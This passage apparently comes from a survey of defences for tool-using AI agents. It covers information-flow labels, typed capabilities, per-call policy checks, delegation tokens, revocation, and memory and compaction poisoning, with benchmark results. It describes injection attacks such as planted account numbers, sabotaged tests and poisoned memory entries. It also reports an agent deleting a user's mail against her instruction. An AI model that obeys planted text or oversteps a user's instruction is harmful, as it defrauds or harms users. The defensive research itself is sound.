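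All four models resisted every stock attack even without policies, so Zhou and colleagues simulated a model that always falls for the injection. Whenever a subagent's input contained an attack, they deleted its real task and gave it only the attacker's text. In 735 runs per model, between 16% and 42% of attacks then succeeded without policies, and none succeeded with them. This is much better evidence for labels than the banking figures, because the protection no longer depends on the model resisting the attack. But the policies also substantially reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack, from 71% to 48% with Claude Opus 4.7.

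Labels can also catch mistakes that involve no attacker. In another test, agents wrote bibliographies on 100 computer science topics. ELBA's tool for adding an entry accepted only values of a type called `Trusted`, which the agent could get from a publication database but couldn't create. None of ELBA's 925 citations had a wrong author, year or DOI (a paper's permanent identifier). An ordinary agent with web search got 19 of 1,002 wrong. The same method would stop an invoice assistant from paying an account number that the model had made up.

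### When the user asks the agent to obey a document

Attacks on Randori succeeded twice, both times with GPT-5.2 and with the same combination of task and attack. The user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The planner endorsed the contents, as the task required, and the money went to the attacker.

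No label can settle this case, because the genuine request and the thief's request have identical labels. The label correctly shows that the payment details came from the file, but the user asked the agent to act on the file. If the check blocks the payment, the agent can't do the job. If the planner endorses the details, whoever controls the file controls the payment. Garby and colleagues consider such attacks out of scope for information-flow control, and the CaMeL paper classifies this case the same way in its evaluation.

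Garby and colleagues removed endorsement from two of the models to measure what it recovers. Qwen3.7-plus fell from 36 to 30 successful runs out of 48, and MiMo-v2.5 fell from 31 to 26. With so few tasks, these differences are well within the margin of error, but their cause is clear. Without endorsement, the agent can't do some of the tasks at all, including three that require it to read a file and then act on the contents.

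In Randori, the planner decides what to endorse and writes each endorsement into the program before it sees any untrusted data. If hostile text produces code that contains an endorsement, that code runs with an untrusted label, so the endorsement has no effect. But nothing prevents the planner from endorsing everything in advance.

Garby and colleagues suggest endorsing only values from a short fixed list. An attacker who can choose among *n* values gains at most log₂ *n* bits of influence, which is 1 bit for a yes or no and 2 bits for one of four categories. This rule would exclude an eight-digit account number, which has 100 million possible values, or almost 27 bits. That is right for the invoice, but the rule would also exclude the endorsements that the banking tasks most need. The number of bits also doesn't reflect what each bit decides, and even 1 bit is too much influence if it determines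 whether the agent closes the user's bank account.

Another option is to let the user endorse data or approve an action while the agent is working, as Prudentia, a successor to Fides, does. When the details of a payment come from a file, the user is the only one who might know whether the file is genuine.

### What Fides leaves out

For secrets, Fides deliberately enforces a weaker property than full noninterference. This property, called *explicit secrecy*, covers data that the agent copies or transforms but not what someone could infer from its decisions. If the agent emails the accountant only when the balance is low, anyone who sees the email learns something about the balance, and explicit secrecy allows this. Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference would be too restrictive, because once the agent had used any tool that may read a secret, it could hardly use another that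 writes something public.

The other relaxation is for small answers. Suppose the user asks the agent to check recent emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar. The planner's next step depends on whether there is a request. In Fides, a quarantined reader can return true or false, with a label marking the answer as untrusted but only one bit. A policy may then let the planner read the answer and still create the event, since a single true or false cannot contain instructions.

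Both relaxations are reasonable, but Garby and colleagues object that they are hard to audit. When a value gets through, a reviewer can't tell whether it is the harmless case the designers meant to allow or a leak. In LLMbda, each exception is written in the program as an `endorse`, which a reviewer can find and question.

Fides's own tests didn't use the relaxation for small answers, and they ran on GPT-4o, a much older model that was easy to attack. An ordinary agent allowed 152 real injections, Fides without policy checks allowed 21, and every design tested with policy checks allowed none. Hiding data from the planner mostly helped by letting the agent complete more tasks under those checks. In the banking suite, policy checks cut the ordinary agent's success rate from 99% to 38%, because reading one untrusted field tainted everything after it. Fides completed 53% of the tasks with the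 same checks.

### Checking the program before it runs

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that does most of the checking before the program runs. The agent writes programs in Scala, whose compiler can track capabilities in Hardy and Miller's sense, meaning that a program can use a file or the network only if it holds a variable that grants access.

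Secret data arrives in a sealed wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's program can apply a function to the contents only if the function holds no capabilities, so the function can't write a file or send a request. The result stays sealed. If the agent prints a sealed value, the model receives only asterisks, while the user's screen shows the real text. For work that needs a language model, such as summarizing a secret report, the program can call a separate trusted model, and the answer comes back sealed.

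CaMeL tracks labels on data as the program runs, while TACIT tracks what each piece of code can do. TACIT's compiler examines every branch, including those that a particular run would skip, so the trick with the skipped branch should fail. With run-time tracking, a secret's label is also easily lost once the secret enters a model's conversation as ordinary text. In TACIT, the secret never enters the conversation.

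The tests used a software project with a folder of secrets. Each model faced 120 combinations of a user task and a planted instruction, plus 11 requests in which the user asked for the secrets outright or under a pretext. With the wrapper, neither model revealed any secrets. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed secrets in 2 of the 131 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The wrapper didn't interfere with legitimate work, as Sonnet completed 99% of the user tasks with it and MiniMax completed 90%.

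Writing typed programs also did little harm to the agents' performance in general. On a customer service benchmark, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of real software bugs, one model scored 1.7 points lower.

A TACIT program could leak a secret through its running time, and the compiler can't check commands that the program starts outside Scala. TACIT and ELBA also let the model read untrusted text and then write more code, so they lose the protection that a fixed plan gives in 97 of the 144 banking pairs. Garby and colleagues point out that security then depends entirely on the types.

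Odersky and colleagues argue that an injection can do real harm only by sending private data somewhere unauthorized or by triggering a capability the agent wasn't given. The invoice theft does neither, because the agent has to be able to pay and an account number isn't a secret. Types can still prevent the theft, but only if the payment tool accepts only accounts from the user's saved list. If it accepts any eight-digit string, a program that pays the thief will compile.

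## Authorizing each tool call and each delegation

If a payment tool accepts any eight-digit string, something between the model and the bank has to decide whether the agent may pay a given account. Labels can support that decision, but only if the harness tracks every value from its source. A simpler method, which also works with ordinary agents that choose one step at a time, has code check the values in each tool call against a written policy just before the call runs.

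### Having a tool and being allowed to use it

Before an agent starts work, developers decide which tools it can see. That decision can't prevent the invoice theft, because the model fills in the account number later. *Per-call authorization* means checking each call, including its argument values, before it takes effect.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, looked for this check in the public code of three widely used toolkits: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. All three let the developer limit which tools the agent gets, but none of them, by default, checks the values in a call against a policy and refuses the call if they violate it.

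LangChain finds the tool by the name the model gave, usually checks that the arguments have the right types, and runs it. LlamaIndex does much the same. Developers can add a human approval step before the tool runs, but they have to know they need one. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and supports keys restricted to certain operations, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies. Mellafe Zuvic didn't examine Stripe's servers, which may check more.

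To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prepared model output calling for a simulated merchant's payout account to be changed to `acct_ATTACKER_999`, and LangChain made the change. The check is missing by default, not because of a bug, and a careful developer can add it. But companies often run high-volume agents on cheap models, which are easier to fool. In a companion test, planted instructions presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models.

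### Five checks on one payment

ScopeGate, the remedy in the same paper, is ordinary code that sits between the model and its tools. Suppose the operator, meaning the organization that runs the agent, has written this entry for the payment tool:

```
pay:
    account:          one of the saved suppliers' accounts
    amount:           0 to 500
    idempotency key:  required
```

ScopeGate applies its checks in order and stops at the first failure:

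1. It looks for the tool in the policy. `pay` is there, so the call continues. A tool that the operator never listed would fail.
2. It compares the account with the allowed values. The thief's account isn't among them, so the theft ends here.
3. It checks the amount against the ceiling. £340 passes, but a model that misread the bill as £3,400 gets a refusal.
4. It looks for an *idempotency key*, an identifier that stays the same when an agent repeats a call, so that the bank can recognize the duplicate and ignore it. The key has to come from the harness, not the model.
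5. It allows the call only if every check has passed. If ScopeGate's own code hits an error, it refuses the call.

The fourth check confirms only that a key is present. If the harness issues a fresh key for every call, the agent can still pay the supplier twice, so the harness should issue one key per invoice. The ceiling is also loose, because the operator set it before anyone knew the size of this bill. If the model transposed two digits and tried to pay £430, the payment would be allowed.

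Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 hand-written bad calls, including some with invisible characters or look-alike letters in account names, values of the wrong type, or strange amounts. It allowed none. A language model then attacked it for 40 rounds, receiving the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorized calls the model proposed, though so few attempts can't rule out rarer failures. In a separate test with two cheap models, it allowed all 10 legitimate calls.

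The hand-written calls had exposed a small coding mistake that let a payment get past an earlier version of the check, even though no language model takes part in it. Computers use a value called NaN ("not a number") for undefined results such as zero divided by zero, and NaN is never greater than any number. The earlier version refused a payment if the amount was greater than the ceiling, so a payment of NaN went through. The current version requires the amount to be a finite number within the range, which excludes NaN.

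### Why the policy must not come from model output

A planted email can change the account number in the call, but ScopeGate still stops the theft because the email can't change the list of allowed accounts. If the model could add accounts to the list, the same email could make it add the thief's account. Mellafe Zuvic therefore bans model output from the policy at every stage, including drafts that a model writes offline before the agent starts.

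Security rules that a model learns from an agent's past runs are vulnerable too. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) found that after one successful attack, one such system learned a rule so broad that its agent completed only 18 of 50 legitimate requests, down from all 50.

A complete ban is limiting, however, because an operator can list the saved suppliers in advance but can't foresee that today's bill is £340, or that the user will next want a summary posted to Slack. Several systems therefore have a model write a policy for each request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) objects that this makes the trusted part of the system probabilistic, since nothing guarantees that the model will grant the least privilege.

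The objection is right about mistakes, but a planted email can't make the model rewrite the policy if the model has seen only the user's request and trusted tool descriptions. The ban still makes sense if the model itself is the problem, because a model with a hidden backdoor or bad aims could write itself a permissive policy.

### Deriving the policy from the request

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes rules about tool names and arguments. Ordinary code checks every call against these rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.

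Progent's main example resembles the request to do whatever Anna asks in her email. The user tells the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. Progent's first policy allows only a search for that email. In the list, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to Slack, so a model proposes a second policy that also allows reading mail and posting to Slack.

By then the model has read untrusted text, so its proposal needs a check. Progent uses an *SMT solver*, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, to search for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one wouldn't. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, Progent applies a new policy *P*′ automatically only when

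*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Any other update, such as adding the Slack tool, is an expansion and needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, restricting messages to that name is a narrowing, so it takes effect at once. If text in one of the emails then leads the model to propose allowing the inbox to be forwarded to a stranger, that is an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

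Narrowing a policy can still help a thief. Suppose the first policy allows a £340 payment to any account, and a hostile email causes the model to restrict payments to the thief's account. The new policy allows fewer calls, so Progent would apply it automatically. The solver is working correctly, but the first policy should have named the supplier's account or required approval for the payment.

With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. The first policy without updates reduced it to 2.5%. Shi and colleagues measured the 1.0% rate while automatically approving every expansion, to simulate a careless user, so the solver's protection did not contribute to that result. When a security-minded person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, which suggests that users would get few approval requests.

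It is less certain how much protection remains when the approver is careless. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may lead the model to loosen its own constraints. Shi and colleagues tested three attacks designed to cause this, again with automatic approval, and the attack success rate rose only slightly.

An approval should also cover one exact call. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a monitor that ties the user's confirmation to a digest, a short fingerprint calculated from the complete call. If the model changes the account number after the user has approved a payment, the fingerprint no longer matches and the approval is void.

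A policy can also specify which source each argument must come from. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a certain bill. The policy requires the recipient to come from that bill, so the monitor blocks a $100 payment to an account from any other message. If the policy lacks a step the task needs, a separate model decides whether to add it.

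On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero and lowered task completion by 2 percentage points when there was no attack. Its measured runtime overhead was 1.63×, compared with 12.95× for CaMeL. But tying the recipient to the bill can't help if the attacker has replaced the bill, which is how both successful attacks on Randori worked.

All these methods need the user's actual words, since a policy derived from a model-written summary inherits whatever the summary got wrong.

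### Giving each source its own fields

When Progent updates a policy, one model reads everything and writes whole rules, so a hostile email could influence any part of a rule. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, instead build each grant from four sources and let each source fill only certain fields. For the invoice, the division might look like this:

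| Source | Fields it controls | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Goal, selected items, destinations, approvals | Pay £340 to this saved supplier |
| Workflow instructions | The procedure | Find the bill, compare it, pay it |
| Tool descriptions | How to call the tool, and with which credentials | `pay` takes an account and an amount |
| Results during the task | Observed values | The text of the PDF |

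In IntentCap, a model drafts a short-lived grant for one action, and ordinary code checks that every field comes from the right source. For a destination, the draft must point to the words in the user's request that name it. In the paper's example, the user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and open an issue in a named GitHub repository. Hidden text in a PDF names the attacker's repository instead, but the user's request doesn't mention that repository, so the code rejects the draft. The same rule blocks the action if the agent simply mistakes a table heading for the repository's name.

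An account number from a PDF can therefore never become the destination of a payment. The user would have to select the supplier or give the number personally. Even pasting the supplier's email into the request might not work, because the prototype can't determine who wrote pasted text and doesn't let it fill fields that carry authority.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe action. It also passed 2,554 of 2,556 applicable checks on legitimate actions. To test whether separating the sources matters, they merged all four sources into one trusted source. The checker then accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94%.

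This is good evidence that the separate fields are responsible for the result. It is weaker evidence than Progent's about live attacks, because replaying recorded events shows only that the checker applies its rules. Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested complete attacks on a running agent or attacks on the labeling of sources, nor have they measured the delay the checks add.

### Taking authority back

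*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines coding agents that keep their permissions after the job is done, and presents PORTICO, a monitor that revokes access when the reason for it ends.

Someone first writes a contract for the task, listing the files the agent starts with, the files it may request later, and the events that end each grant. In the paper's example, an agent has to carry a timeout setting from one source file into another. It starts with access to the first file and its tests. When it requests the second file, PORTICO issues a *handle*, an opaque reference that allows only one kind of access to that file until the grant ends. When the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handle and refuses any later call that uses it.

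The event that ends a grant has to come from a source the monitor trusts, such as a test run the monitor launched. The model can't end or extend a grant by writing that it has or hasn't finished. Likewise, permission to pay the invoice should end when the bank confirms the payment.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with an otherwise identical system that never withdrew a grant. Agents completed all 10 tasks under both systems. When they tried to read the file again, PORTICO refused all 10 attempts and the other system allowed all 10. In six further cases, a script tried to write with an old handle. PORTICO blocked every write, and the other system allowed them all. These results follow almost directly from the designs. They confirm that the code works but don't measure how often an agent misuses leftover access.

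Restricting permissions can keep agents from finishing tasks. On a set of 37 coding tasks, each run five times, agents completed 97% of runs with a fixed list of permitted actions. When they had only a narrow initial grant and couldn't request more, they completed 21%. Letting them request temporary grants raised this to 87%. Revoking grants can also prevent agents from finishing. In 42 combinations of a model and a task on real Python projects, agents completed 31 with revocation and all 42 without it. Some contracts ended a grant too early or gave the agent no trusted way to get it back. A person also has to write the contracts, and Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long that takes.

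Another comparison tested whether hiding unavailable actions from the agent helps. In one version, the agent could propose a wide range of actions, but PORTICO still checked every call. No forbidden action took effect in either version. PORTICO refused more proposals from agents that saw more options in one set of tasks (84 against 67), but fewer in another (39 against 48). Hiding tools therefore seems to add little protection if the per-call check is strict enough.

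Revocation has no effect on what the model has already read, such as last month's payslips.

### Passing authority to a subagent

When a lead agent delegates part of a job, the subagent needs some authority. The basic rule is that an agent can pass on no more authority than it has. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) enforces this rule with signed tokens.

If a proposed call satisfies the policy, AgentCap issues a token that names the agent, the session, the action and the resource. The token also has an expiry time and a budget, which is the number of calls it allows. In the paper's banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. A gateway in front of the tool verifies the signature and these limits before it forwards the call. A parent can create a token for a child only if

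action′ = action, resource′ = resource

budget′ ≤ budget, expiry′ ≤ expiry, depth′ < depth

where the marked values belong to the child. The depth is the number of further times an agent may pass the token on. It falls at each step, so every chain of delegation has to end. The gateway follows the chain back to the original token and refuses the call if any link is invalid.

A token works only for the named agent in the session that produced it. Even if two agents can exchange messages, an agent outside the chain can't use a copied token. An assistant that handles one customer's mail therefore can't use the authority of an assistant that handles another's.

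The inequalities compare a child with its parent but not with its siblings. If a lead agent may make one payment and gives each of three subagents a token for one payment, all three tokens satisfy the rule. To hold the subagents to one payment between them, the gateway would also have to count their payments against a single total. Limiting the combined effect of many permitted calls is still a general weakness, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* names it as one of the two main unresolved gaps in the field.

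On AgentDojo's 949 attacks, AgentCap reduced the success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o, and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. Without attacks, AgentCap reduced the share of tasks completed by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o aimed only to change what the agent said, which no check on tool calls can prevent. The others used an argument that the policy didn't protect, or a value from a field that nobody had labeled as untrusted.

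Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran Progent on the same tasks. It let through more attacks than AgentCap, and with GPT-4o it completed 68% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with AgentCap's 78%. Part of AgentCap's lead may come from human authorship, because they wrote its policies by hand after reading the benchmark's tool and task descriptions, while a model generated Progent's policies for each request. AgentDojo doesn't test delegation, so they used small scenarios of their own, in which AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen a delegated token or use it in another session.

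AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent and lowers it after every refused call. With the default settings, three refusals in a row remove all the agent's authority. This stops an agent that keeps probing for gaps, but a stranger could shut down the invoice assistant by sending an email that provokes three forbidden calls in a row.

### A separate grant for each coding agent

A child token in AgentCap has the same resource as its parent, so a parent with access to a folder can't pass on access to just one file. A parent in CapScope, the coding harness that Bouras and colleagues built around their Cap[*e*, *φ*] pairs, can do this by giving the child a stricter test *φ*.

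Before the agents read any file, a model uses the user's request and the project's file names to predict what the task will need. The harness turns this prediction into a fixed ceiling on permissions. Each subagent gets its own grant within that ceiling, and the harness checks every call against the calling agent's grant.

Suppose a developer asks for a fix to some failing login tests. One subagent, the runner, runs the tests, and another, the patcher, edits the code. A sabotaged test prints an official-looking instruction to replace a signing key in an ordinary source file. The attacker knows the new key and could forge logins with it. A policy for the whole task has to allow edits to source files, because the fix requires one. But the runner is the subagent that reads the instruction, and CapScope doesn't let the runner edit anything.

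Bouras and colleagues tested five small Python repairs, with an attack in one of five places and four ways to assign authority. Each row of the table covers 75 runs:

| Authority | Attacks that took effect | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
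| CapScope, with a grant for each agent | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The fixed list was almost useless because the attacks were requests for ordinary project actions that no such list forbids. Separate grants prevented most of the attacks that got past a shared policy, without reducing the number of repairs. Progent used a single shared policy in its test with several agents, so it may have the same weakness. CapScope was slow partly because agents often repeated a call after a refusal, and five runs reached the 15-minute limit. The tests used one inexpensive model, so the attack counts may not hold for stronger models.

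All three attacks that succeeded against CapScope came through AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that the harness loads automatically. The lead agent reads this file before deciding what to delegate, so text planted in it can lead the agent to request a grant that helps the attacker. The harness will issue that grant if it falls within the ceiling. A grant may also be wider than the subtask requires, such as access to a whole folder when one file would be enough.

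Narrow grants also can't stop a subagent from getting another agent to act for it. The runner can't change the signing key, but it can report the message to the lead agent, which may pass it to the patcher as part of the repair. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a policy that bars an untrusted agent from using any tool above the lowest sensitivity level, whether directly or through a trusted agent. That would protect the key, but if the runner counts as untrusted because it reads test output, the policy could also keep the patcher from fixing a genuine test failure that the runner reports.

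## Dividing memory and keeping the user's words intact

An agent's notes can mislead it long after the task that produced them. Suppose the thief's email about the supplier's new bank account arrives in March, while the agent is only sorting mail, and the agent saves the note "Hartley Print's account is now 41872093" for later. In April the user asks it to pay Hartley Print. The planner still doesn't read mail, but it does read the notes, and nothing in them shows that the number came from a stranger.

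Memory carries information from one task to later ones, so it can undo divisions that hold within a single task. Even the payee check fails if the agent can write to the list of saved accounts. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that passes off "forward outgoing invoices to this address" as the user's preference. An agent that stores this preference might leak every later invoice, whereas an agent without memory might leak only one.

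### Four kinds of memory

The *working context* is what the model reads in the current session. Context compaction replaces older parts of it with a *summary* written by the model. *Long-term memory* persists between sessions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides it into facts, records of past tasks, and reusable procedures. Procedures are the most dangerous to corrupt because the agent carries them out step by step. *Instruction files* hold standing directions, like the AGENTS.md file through which attacks got past CapScope.

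In many agents, one model can write to all four. A safer division might look like this:

| Store | Who should write it | Who should read it | Record of origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working context | The harness | The module doing the current job | Who sent each message or result |
| Summary | A model without tools | The module doing the job, but not the authorizer | That a model wrote it, and the least trusted source it used |
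| Long-term memory | Code, after checking an entry that a model proposes | Modules whose task falls within the entry's scope | Source, scope, time of writing and permitted use |
| Instruction files | The user or developer; the agent may only propose changes | The planner | Who approved each version |

Instruction files need the strictest rule because harnesses often present them as the user's words. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Code inserts a project's CLAUDE.md file into a user message in the next session. An agent that can edit this file, or an attacker who briefly controls that agent, can therefore give the agent instructions in the user's name.

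The fields for long-term memory come largely from *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026). In Louck's design, ordinary code records the source of each entry when the agent saves it. The code identifies the source by the channel the text arrived on, never by the wording, because an attacker controls the wording. The source determines whether the agent may use the entry to support an action, to inform an answer, or for neither.

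### One planted entry, many later sessions

Dash and colleagues describe four ways for an attacker's text to get into an agent's long-term memory. The text can include an explicit instruction to remember something. It can resemble information the agent has standing instructions to save. It can survive compaction into a stored summary. Or the agent can turn a finished task into a procedure that includes a step the attacker suggested.

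Two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, were tested on 3,240 cases, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. On average across the types of attack, planted content entered OpenClaw's memory 34% of the time and Hermes's memory 67% of the time. Of the entries that got in, 17% influenced OpenClaw in a later session, compared with 65% for Hermes. OpenClaw reads its memory only when it runs a search, while Hermes saves more freely and puts its stored memory into every new session. Hermes's habits help an agent with long jobs, but they also make it easier to poison. The rates might differ with other models.

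Detectors built for prompt injection missed many of these attacks. The best of four caught 84% of the attacks with recognizable signals, such as an explicit command to remember something, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past experience. Adapting it to memory attacks didn't help. This is unsurprising, since a notice with the wrong account number may otherwise look normal. Dash and colleagues recommend putting checks where the agent writes to memory, with narrow rules on what it may save and a recorded source for every entry.

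Yang and colleagues tracked single planted instructions through five memory systems. They arranged AgentDojo tasks into sequences of sessions, planted text in one tool result in the first session, and did not intervene again. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of sequences, depending on the memory system. After another model tuned the planted text to each system, the range was 30% to 71%.

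Storing the text didn't always lead to harm. The memory system Graphiti stored it 98% of the time but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks, because its search returns short facts that can leave out the planted part. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 48 ordinary conversations, attacks on another system, Letta, stopped working, but attacks on a third, Memora, still succeeded at least once in 45% of sequences.

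Planted text can also spread to other memory entries. When the agent acts on a poisoned entry, the memory system stores a record of that session, which may repeat the planted instruction. Deleting the original entry then isn't enough, so anyone cleaning up the memory also needs to know which later entries came from it.

### How an entry loses its source

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether memory systems keep track of who said what. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user states a claim, such as their home city, and in the other, the same claim comes from a source that can't speak for the user. Seven models then wrote memories from these conversations under seven sets of instructions.

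In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model stored at least some unauthorized claims as if they had more authority than their source. In the other, it stored none of the unauthorized claims. Most models avoided the mistake mainly because they did not store the claims. On average, they kept 26% of the unauthorized claims and gave too much authority to about two thirds of those.

The next test measured how agents act on such memories. When an entry had lost its source, agents took the forbidden action 50% of the time. They took the same action 49% of the time when the user had authorized it, so they couldn't tell the two cases apart. Naming the source in the entry's text reduced the 50% rate only to 41%, while adding a separate label, *Authorized*, *Attested* or *Unendorsed*, reduced it to 6%. An attested entry records that a trusted source asserted something, which doesn't show that the user wants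 the agent to act on it. An unendorsed entry can serve as background but can't justify a protected action without the user's approval.

Software can produce these labels automatically. In a complete run, a model identified the message behind each memory, and code turned that message's role into a label. Forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, and the agent completed 140 authorized tasks instead of 139. But the protection in these tests depended on the acting model following the labels. GPT-5.4 mini took the forbidden action 33% of the time even with correct labels, so having code check the label before the tool call is safer.

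An attacker can also try to change an entry's apparent source. Louck describes three ways this can happen: the agent may rewrite a web page as its own note, a trusted tool may repeat the attacker's text, or several planted pages may seem to confirm each other. In Louck's design, as with the labels in Fides, anything derived from untrusted text remains untrusted. An untrusted value can justify an action only if two independent trusted sources confirm it, such as a company's supplier register and the bank, or if the user approves that exact action.

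Across eight models, attacks of these three kinds succeeded 68% of the time with no defense and never with Louck's defense. Without the option to confirm a value, the agent completed 77% of legitimate work instead of 96%, because it could no longer act on any outside information. The defense depends on the code labeling each channel correctly, and untrusted entries can still bias the agent's answers.

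### Permissions that change without an attacker

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, had OpenClaw look through her inbox and suggest what to delete. She told it not to act until she said so. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that it deleted her mail anyway, and that she had to run to the computer to stop it. The same approach had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She explained that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which "lost my original instruction" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

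Memory can also create permissions that nobody gave. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, measured this with invented company histories that contain no attacks. In one, a manager lets a buyer spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a caterer, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, an accounting record lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The record has no authority to change the permission, but the model that maintains the memory copies the category into it, and the agent then places a $6,000 order for refreshments.

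When the model wrote the memory once from the full history, agents carried out about 1% of the requests they should have refused. When it repeatedly updated the memory without seeing the older messages again, they carried out 15% with plain-text memories and 28% with structured records. In the worst case, the structured records contained a false permission for 45.4% of unauthorized requests.

Once a false permission was in memory, agents acted on it 99% of the time. With a corrected memory, they did so in 1 of 390 trials. Improving the model that acts would therefore not have helped, because the action was allowed according to the evidence it had.

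Each remedy they tried had a drawback:

- Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every third batch of messages reduced unauthorized actions from 28% to 4% without blocking more legitimate ones. But in one small test, two ordinary updates after the last rebuild were enough to bring the rate to 48%.
- Keeping only permissions whose cited sources all had the power to grant them reduced unauthorized actions from 24% to 7%. It also reduced legitimate actions from 93% to 53%, because it deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague.
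- Telling the model to record only permissions from authorized approvers helped in purchasing and finance but nearly doubled unauthorized actions in cybersecurity, where more of the model's updates failed and old permissions stayed in force.

The agent's own activity can also cause errors in its memory. When Cerruti and colleagues added a log of the agent's decisions to its history, the model created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own log lines. It created 4 when they added neutral messages instead.

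I think model-written memory should not hold permissions. Authority comes from the user's messages, which ordinary code can store word for word, for example in the session log.

### When a summary takes the user's place

Progent and similar systems derive their policy from the user's request. Fei and colleagues call the position of the latest user message the *request slot*, because Progent reads the request from there. The original design derives a policy once per session, which works badly when the user has more than one request. In a test with two tasks per session, agents completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions under the first policy, and in 41 when Progent derived a new policy. Fei and colleagues therefore had Progent derive a policy for every request.

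All 1,108 recorded automatic compactions, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in OpenAI's Codex, placed the summary in the conversation as a user message. An authorizer that reads the latest user message therefore treats a model's summary of the whole session, including what strangers wrote, as the user's request.

In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March. One transaction contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent refuses the transfer because answering the question doesn't require a payment. The session is then compacted, and the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. The new policy that Progent derives from the summary allows exactly one transfer, to the attacker, and Progent enforces this policy correctly.

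The effect depends on where the summary is placed. In banking tests, a summary in the request slot led Progent to allow something new in 21 of 30 cases, and the new policy named the attacker's account in 16. When the same kind of summary appeared as a tool result, none of the 28 policies changed.

Recent models are good at flagging planted instructions when summarizing. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 marked the attacker's account as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it. But they rarely flagged an account number the attacker had written as plain data.

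Fei and colleagues then tested a case that ought to be easy, in which the user has already named the payee. The user gives the agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice, which the attacker wrote, states a different account. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent. The table shows how often the resulting policy allowed a payment to the attacker's account:

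| Model that wrote the policy | Derived from the summary | Derived from the user's own messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 290 of 320 (91%) | 0 of 80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 189 of 320 (59%) | 0 of 80 |

The summaries recorded both accounts side by side, and the policy writer often allowed either. When GPT-5.4 mini acted as the agent under these policies, it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

### Why a better summary doesn't solve it

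A developer could tell the summarizing model to leave out account numbers, so that a policy could name the attacker's account only by luck. Fei and colleagues prove that the chance of this is at most ℓ² × 2⁻ʰ, where ℓ is the length of the policy in characters and *h* is the number of bits needed to guess the account. For a random eight-digit number and a policy of 1,000 characters, the bound is 1%. But a policy that doesn't name a payee may allow payment to anyone. With a prompt designed to suppress such details, the policy still allowed the attacker's transfer in 41% of banking cases.

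A second theorem covers any authorizer that sees only text, with no separate record of who wrote which part. Let *p*_L be the probability that it allows a payment to the account in a genuine notice, and *p*_A the probability that it allows one to the account in a forged notice. Then

*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV

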